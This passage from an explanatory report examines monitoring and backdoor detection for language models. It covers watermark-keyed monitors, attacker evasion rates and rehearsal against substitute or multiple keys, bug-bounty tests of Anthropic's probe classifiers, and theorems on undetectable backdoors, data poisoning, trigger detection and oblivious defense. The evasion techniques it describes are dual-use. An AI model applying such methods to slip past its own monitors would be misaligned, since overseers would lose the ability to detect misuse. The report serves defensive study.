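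Aremu and colleagues attribute the fall from 68% to 37% to the key, because evading one random direction doesn't help an attacker evade another. This explains why rehearsal didn't help, but not why attackers who rehearsed did worse than those who hadn't. The two rates may be based on different prompts. The 68% is a share of the cases in which the original model gave a harmful answer, while the 37% comes from prompts selected because they had produced harmful answers and evaded a detector with another key. Both rates also leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how many prompts an attacker would need to get a harmful answer.

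The informed attack also did worse than the uninformed one against both guard models, which suggests it was weak. It used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as a substitute for both, although an attacker could have downloaded the real models. With an exact copy, anything that passed in rehearsal would also have passed in deployment, so the guard models' rates of 79% and 85% are probably too low.

The comparison with ActProbe is the best evidence that the key helps, because both monitors were trained on the same data. Uninformed attackers evaded them at similar rates, 75% and 68%. Practising on a substitute raised evasion of ActProbe to 93% but gave attackers no advantage against the watermark. The key seems to have removed the benefit of practising, but it did not prevent most of the evasions that needed no practice.

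Those failures are common. On three other kinds of published, uninformed jailbreak, the watermark missed 34%, 46% and 67% of harmful answers. It had the lowest evasion rate on two of them, but on the third it missed 46% and ActProbe missed 33%. Across all four kinds, the watermark's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96, so it usually ranked harmful answers above harmless ones. It missed so many at a 1% false-positive rate because the scores of the lowest-scoring harmful answers overlapped with those of the highest-scoring harmless ones.

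Even a 68% evasion rate could deter someone who needs many harmful answers. If each answer had an independent 68% chance of escaping detection, the chance that five would all escape is only 15%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a person who finds a prompt that works will probably reuse it, and the key stays the same until the provider changes it.

### Rehearsing against four keys

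On average, 37% of the prompts that evaded the monitor under one key also evaded it under another, but this ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Aremu and colleagues suggest that these prompts lead to answers with a weak signal under any key. If so, an attacker could find them by testing prompts against several keys and keeping only those that evade the monitor under all of them.

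They tested this with 1,000 candidate prompts and four keys. Only 16 candidates produced harmful answers that evaded all four detectors, and 6 of those 16, or 37.5%, also evaded a fifth. If each key gave a prompt a separate 37% chance of passing, the share that passed all four would be

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.019

If a prompt had a separate 37% chance of passing each key, about 19 prompts in 1,000 would pass four keys, close to the 16 observed, and 37% of those would pass a fifth. If all the transfer came from prompts that worked against every key, 370 would have passed the first four keys and all 370 would also have passed the fifth. The results are much closer to the first case, which is good news for the defender and counts against the suggestion that the same answers are weak under every key.

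But with only 16 survivors, the 95% confidence interval for the fifth key runs from 18% to 61%, so rehearsing against four keys might help considerably. The agreement between 16 and 19 is also weaker than it appears, because a candidate could fail either by setting off a detector or by not producing a harmful answer.

Aremu and colleagues also give an overall success rate of 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000. This measures the attacker's effort more than the risk of detection. The attacker discards 984 of the 1,000 candidates in private and sends the provider only the remaining 16, of which 6 succeed.

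### The cost to the model

Unlike a probe, the watermark changes the model. The average score across ten random seeds fell on six of seven standard benchmarks. The largest losses were 2.2 percentage points on a programming test, 1.7 on school maths problems and 1.4 on following instructions. The seventh benchmark, a reasoning test, showed no loss, and the average change over all seven was about one point.

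That loss is small for a company whose main concern is misuse, but developers compete over differences of this size, and an ordinary probe doesn't reduce the model's ability at all. The loss may be smaller in larger models. A version with 14 billion parameters scored the same on following instructions with and without the watermark, though Aremu and colleagues report no other ability test for it.

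Replacing the key takes more work than it would for a cipher, because the provider has to fine-tune the model again, set a new threshold and repeat its tests before release. Four hours of training is manageable for a small model, but a company with a very large model might hesitate to repeat the process every month. It might instead build in several directions at once and switch between them, as the experiment with 20 people suggests, but nobody has tested whether that would resist attackers.

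### Attackers outside the test

The attackers in these experiments knew the method and could make as many substitute monitors as they liked, but they could attack only by sending prompts. They could not query the real detector or change the model's weights. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers with more access.

The test does not cover a provider that uses the watermark to stop harmful answers in real time, because each visible block reveals the monitor's decision to the attacker. The provider can avoid this by recording alerts silently and reviewing them later, which still helps it investigate misuse and improve its defences.

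The watermarked weights also have to stay private, even if the original model is public. Fine-tuning has tied harmful answers to the key, so an attacker who compared the two sets of weights, as WeightWatch does, might find the key. The watermark is therefore useful only to a company that hosts the model without releasing the watermarked weights.

A fine-tuning service has a different problem, because training on customers' data changes the watermarked model. The paper's appendices cover training settings, larger models and other model families, but don't test whether later fine-tuning weakens the watermark. It may, because harmless fine-tuning largely removed the safeguards that one Llama model had gained from training against probes, and a watermark is also a recent, limited change to the weights.

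Before relying on the watermark, a fine-tuning service would need to know:

- how far the detection rate falls and the false-positive rate rises after ordinary customer training, with the old threshold and with a new one;
- whether training on harmful answers weakens the link between harm and the key more than ordinary training does;
- whether the provider can restore the watermark afterwards without undoing what the customer paid for;
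- whether a customer who knows the method, but not the key, can choose data that weakens the watermark.

The last question matters most for security, because models fine-tuned to evade monitors have evaded even monitors that researchers fitted later. Customers who supply only data would probably find such evasion harder. Giving each customer a separate key would at least stop one leak from exposing every model, but each customer would also need a separate watermark.

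### Private probes in deployed systems

Large AI companies already keep a lot secret. An outsider can read how Google builds its probes for Gemini but doesn't have the probes or Gemini's weights, so they can't compute the activations needed to train a close substitute. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that such providers may already benefit from attackers' uncertainty, and say a key is most useful when the underlying model is public or easy to approximate.

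One of their experiments gives an idea of how much it helps a defender when attackers are unsure which model they are attacking. They developed informed attacks on a watermarked Mistral model and sent the same prompts to Qwen. With no monitor, only 12% to 32% of the prompts got a harmful answer from Qwen, depending on the kind of attack. With a watermark, 0.2% to 13% got a harmful answer and escaped detection. Most of the attacks therefore failed even without the watermark, because they had been developed on a different model.

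Google's probe was unreliable against unfamiliar prompts even though it was secret. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of harmful prompts disguised with published jailbreaks. It missed 42.5% of harmful prompts in an automated red-teaming test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed more of the published jailbreaks (8.7%) but fewer of the rewritten requests (20.7%).

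A secret key would probably not have helped much with the rewritten requests, because a key protects only against attackers who rehearse, and a single rewrite gives them no chance to. For the same reason, a key would probably not have helped much with the 68% of harmful answers that escaped the watermark in the uninformed attack.

Prompts that weren't tailored to a monitor can also get past it. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, which had succeeded on 77 of 88 harmful goals before monitoring. Their probe caught most of the successful attacks but missed at least one for 16 of the goals. An attacker who happened to have one of the missed recordings would have needed no knowledge of the probe.

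Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most demanding test of a private probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate language-model classifier. The system combines both scores to make the final decision. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

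Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could defeat the system using only its public-style interface. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One participant found what Cunningham and colleagues call a high-risk vulnerability, a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

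These participants had an advantage over the attackers in the watermark study because they could learn from a refusal that an attempt had failed. They were also human, and people often find attacks that automated searches miss. But their test defined success much more strictly. A method that got one harmful answer past the monitor would count as an evasion in the watermark study but wouldn't count in Anthropic's main results, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

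One vulnerability is also too few for a precise estimate. An older Anthropic system, with no probe, had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if attempts were independent. The new system is probably more robust, but luck could explain the difference. Rewards also don't attract every capable attacker. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system, also without a probe, but experts working outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

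Anthropic's result also reflects the whole system, not just the probe. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining the probe with a small text classifier worked much better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The experiment did not vary what the attackers knew, so it can't show how much of the protection came from keeping the probe secret.

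Researchers could measure what a key adds by asking the same people to attack two versions of one private model, one with an ordinary probe and one with a watermark. They could then leak each monitor's parameters, replace them, and repeat the test. A provider can easily replace a leaked probe without changing the model, but the new probe will probably resemble the old one. Replacing a leaked watermark key requires fine-tuning the model again, but the new direction is almost unrelated to the one the attacker knows.

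## What theory says about detecting a tampered model

Experiments can only test attacks that someone has thought of, but a proof can cover every attack or every detector of a given kind, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Two simpler results, each provable in a few lines, help explain these theorems.

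### A limit on every detector

A detector computes a reading from a model, such as a score, and flags the model if the reading falls in some set A. Let P(A) be the probability that a clean model's reading falls in A, and Q(A) the same probability for a tampered model. P(A) is then the false-positive rate and Q(A) the detection rate. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of readings, so

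detection rate − false-positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

A detector that makes some of its decisions at random can't beat this limit, because its two rates are averages over several such sets.

Suppose a scanner gives one of three readings:

| Reading | Clean models | Tampered models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 25% |

The distance is the sum of the differences for the readings that are more common among tampered models. Medium readings contribute 5 percentage points and high readings 15, so the distance is 0.20. A detector that flags both readings reaches the limit, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the limit on the detection rate is 21%, but the best possible detector, which flags one in ten high readings, catches only 2.5% of tampered models.

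Extra readings help only if they add information. Two independent readings of this kind would raise the distance from 0.20 to 0.27, while two that always agreed would leave it unchanged.

A monitor computes its reading from the model, so any test that uses the reading is also a test of the whole model. The readings from clean and tampered models therefore can't be further apart than the models themselves. No weight or activation monitor can separate clean and tampered models that are close in every respect, and even when the models are far apart, a monitor may measure something that barely differs between them. An adaptive attacker tries to bring the readings closer together, and this bound doesn't show how close they can get while the tampered model remains harmful and capable.

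### Why there is always a trace

A language model chooses each token from a list of scores, z = Uh, where h is the final activation and U is the matrix of output weights. Suppose an original and an altered model receive the same prompt, choose tokens by the same rule with the same random numbers, and give different replies. At the first token where the replies differ, both models have read exactly the same text, so their scores must differ. Writing the altered model's values as z′, U′ and h′,

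z′ − z = U′(h′ − h) + (U′ − U)h

If the final activations and the output weights were both unchanged, the right-hand side would be zero and the models would have chosen the same token. Since they chose different tokens, the activations, the weights or both must have changed. This must also be true of DarkIdol, the altered Llama that Messenger's scanner missed.

A monitor can still miss the trace because it reads only part of the model's state. The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues reads at most seven independent directions. If activations have 4,096 entries, they can change along 4,089 others without affecting the seven readings. On average, 7/4,096, or 0.17%, of the squared length of a random change would lie in the directions the monitor reads. Fine-tuning doesn't change activations at random, which is why seven well-chosen directions worked as well as they did.

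Defenders also can't use the argument to work out where to look. A tampered model's activations may differ only on inputs that contain an unknown trigger, and harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights. A monitor therefore has to distinguish traces of harmful changes from traces of harmless ones, and the total variation distance between their distributions limits how well it can do that.

### Backdoors that efficient inspectors cannot find

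*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers trained by an untrusted party. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor.

A bank that can only query a model can't find out whether it has a backdoor. This result covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Even an inspector who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find, in any feasible time, an input on which they differ. Seeing some applications that were altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help the inspector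 produce new ones. Someone who reads the weights might notice the backdoor, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is hidden there, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

The result for inspectors who see the weights covers far fewer models. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output layer. Even when the inspector has all the weights and the training data, any polynomial-time test does almost no better than guessing. A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

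The proof for one type of network assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and these problems involve finding a nearly shortest step from one point to another. The proof for a second type assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

Both theorems apply only to inspectors with limited computing power. The clean and backdoored models may be far apart in total variation distance, so a detector with unlimited computing power might tell them apart.

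Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some deeper networks, even unlimited computing power is not enough. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that shortens it, and training never changes this layer.
- The other layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between their inputs by more than a limited factor.
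- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is then at most about √(m/n), where n is the number of entries in the input and m is the number after the first layer. If the first layer reduces a million entries to a hundred, the distance is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No detector with a 1% false-positive rate could then catch more than about 2% of the backdoored models.

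The backdoor in this theorem lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A network's weights reveal almost nothing about whether anyone knows how to find its pairs.

### Why the theorems don't cover an ordinary fine-tune

The theorem about queries is about hidden behaviour that only the holder of a key can trigger. If someone has removed a model's safeguards, the model complies with ordinary harmful requests, so anyone can detect the tampering by sending it such requests. A defender who downloads a model can read its weights as well as query it.

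The theorems about visible weights require a first layer that stays random, but developers normally train all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorems also compare a backdoored model with one trained honestly from fresh random weights, so the inspector has no original weights to subtract. With a fine-tuned model, the starting point is usually known.

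A later result extends to some language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

So nobody has proved that an attacker can make an ordinary fine-tune undetectable. Nobody has proved that a monitor can always detect one, either.

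### Did the assumptions survive 2026?

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the backdoor theorems, although it is one of several results AI systems produced in 2026 that might seem to threaten the cryptography behind them. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted it with a subexponential algorithm, but did not prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The backdoor theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problems. A subexponential algorithm can be much slower than a polynomial one. For example, 2^√n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

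It has no practical effect on them either, at least in OpenAI's version. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

In August, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which threatened the assumption that these problems are hard. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by August 15, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that the algorithm could not work and that no repair to Simon's analysis would fix it.

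Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also described an attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Weakening one signature scheme doesn't show that lattice problems are easy in general, let alone that one-way functions don't exist.

The most recent findings are harder to assess because the details are secret. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing recent mathematical advances. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the agency did not name the affected systems. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic then said that the weaknesses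 their researchers had found do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. Several of those standards rely on lattice problems, so the companies' statement is indirect evidence that the lattice assumption still holds.

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would undermine one of the 2022 proofs about inspectors who see the weights. It would not make the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues detectable, because their bound on the total variation distance doesn't depend on cryptography. But it would let people other than the trainer find the hidden pairs, so the trainer would lose that advantage.

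### Attackers who supply only data

The trainers in these theorems can choose a model's weights or random numbers. A customer of a fine-tuning service usually can't, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference matters. Its theorem covers backdoors where the model gets information about the trigger rule only from the labels on its training examples, which mark whether it should misbehave on each input.

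The proof treats training as learning the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves on the intended inputs, anyone can use that model to test whether a new input is a trigger. A defender with 1,000 similar examples could run the same training and obtain an approximate copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, training can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model also has to learn the key's effect from the labels.

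Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was an instance of a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This is good news for fine-tuning services, but it applies only after a defender has collected labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from red-teaming or an investigation. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested, so it doesn't cover a customer who selects training inputs that themselves carry extra information about the rule.

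### When a defender can catch the trigger

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance if a monitor can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a type of input and an original function from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
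2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function, as someone with a model's weights would. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make defence impossible.

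With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning is close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/d. d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly takes a small random sample of the function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. Small samples usually contain none of the altered answers, so the vote tends to give the original function's answer. If the function's answer differs from the vote, the defender flags the input.

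If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees that the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time, given enough votes. If d were a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the guarantee would be meaningless unless ε were well below one in 15 billion.

This defence can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers nearly anything a computer can do quickly. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an efficient defence for every possible network probably doesn't exist, though there could still be one for the networks people actually train.

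Decision trees show that defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If every input is equally likely, an answer reached after 20 tests applies to only about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs must involve an unusually long path in either the original or the altered tree, and random inputs rarely follow such paths in a tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to an input and flag it if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no examples.

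Like an activation monitor, the defence for decision trees checks how the model reached its answer. It comes with a proof that a hidden exception must leave a particular sign, but nobody has proved anything comparable for a language model's activations.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them, and credits the analogy to Or Zamir.

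The idea comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, a user can draw a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 = 57, then 45 − 20 = 25, and finally 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

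Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. To get an output for one input, the defender picks two random points on a line through that input and runs the model on those points instead. If the model outputs 14 at a distance of 2 from the input and 20 at a distance of 4, the output rises by 3 per unit of distance, so the output at the original input should be 8. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Any backdoor on the original input has no effect, because the defender never runs the model on that input.

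The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region with no dents or holes, and that the model is accurate on nearly all of them. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, the number of entries in each input, but small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor proportional to n. A similar method works when the correct answers are close to a polynomial, though errors can then grow much faster.

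Another method cleans a whole model at once. It applies when the inputs are strings of plus and minus ones and the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which combines simple patterns that each have a substantial weight. A function that depends on only a few entries of the input is one example. An accurate model must contain all the important patterns, whatever else its trainer has added. The defender queries the model to find these patterns, then re-estimates their weights from trusted data. The resulting model is almost independent of any choice the attacker made.

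The defender can check a model's average accuracy on a small random sample. But security also depends on the assumed form of the correct answers, which the attacker must not be able to influence. These methods don't transfer directly to language models, because no known simple formula describes the right reply to every request. They also fail on a model with its safeguards removed. Such a model gives the wrong kind of answer to harmful requests in general, so querying it on other harmful requests would not recover a refusal.

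A defender can disable some backdoors more simply by adding random noise to copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this works if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the backdoor needs only a small change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

### Comparing the file with a trusted copy

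When a downloaded model is supposed to be identical to a known release, the defender can avoid all these difficulties by comparing the two files bit by bit and rejecting the download if any bit differs. The result is always "identical" for a clean model and "different" for a tampered one, so the total variation distance between the two cases is 1. The comparison catches every alteration, including a backdoor that no efficient inspector could find by studying the weights, and it raises no false alarms.

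A defender who has no full copy of the original model can compare hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody should be able to make a different file with the same one. A direct comparison doesn't need that assumption. The defender also has to get the correct hash from a source the attacker can't alter.

Bit-exact comparison is unavailable or unhelpful in several common situations:

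- **The model is a fine-tune.** Its weights are meant to differ from the original's, so a mismatch reveals nothing about harm.
- **Someone has converted or compressed the file.** Storing weights less precisely changes their bits even if the model behaves almost identically. The defender would have to repeat the same conversion on the trusted copy.
- **The original is untrustworthy.** A matching file may contain a backdoor that was there from the start.
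- **The model runs on someone else's computer.** A user who only receives replies can't check which weights produced them.

When a fine-tune comes as an adapter, the defender can narrow the search for tampering by getting the base model from a trusted source, verifying that it is an exact copy, and loading the adapter separately. Any tampering must then be in the adapter, although the defender still has to judge whether the adapter is harmful.

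A defender could also repeat the fine-tuning with the same data, settings and random numbers, and compare the resulting weights. An exact match is hard to get because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so two runs can produce different weights even without tampering, unless the software fixes the order.

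In verifiable training, the trainer would supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure. The customer could check this proof with much less work than repeating the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest trainer could otherwise follow every other step correctly and still plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also suits only customers who can specify the whole procedure, because a proof that a company followed its own procedure doesn't show that the procedure is safe.
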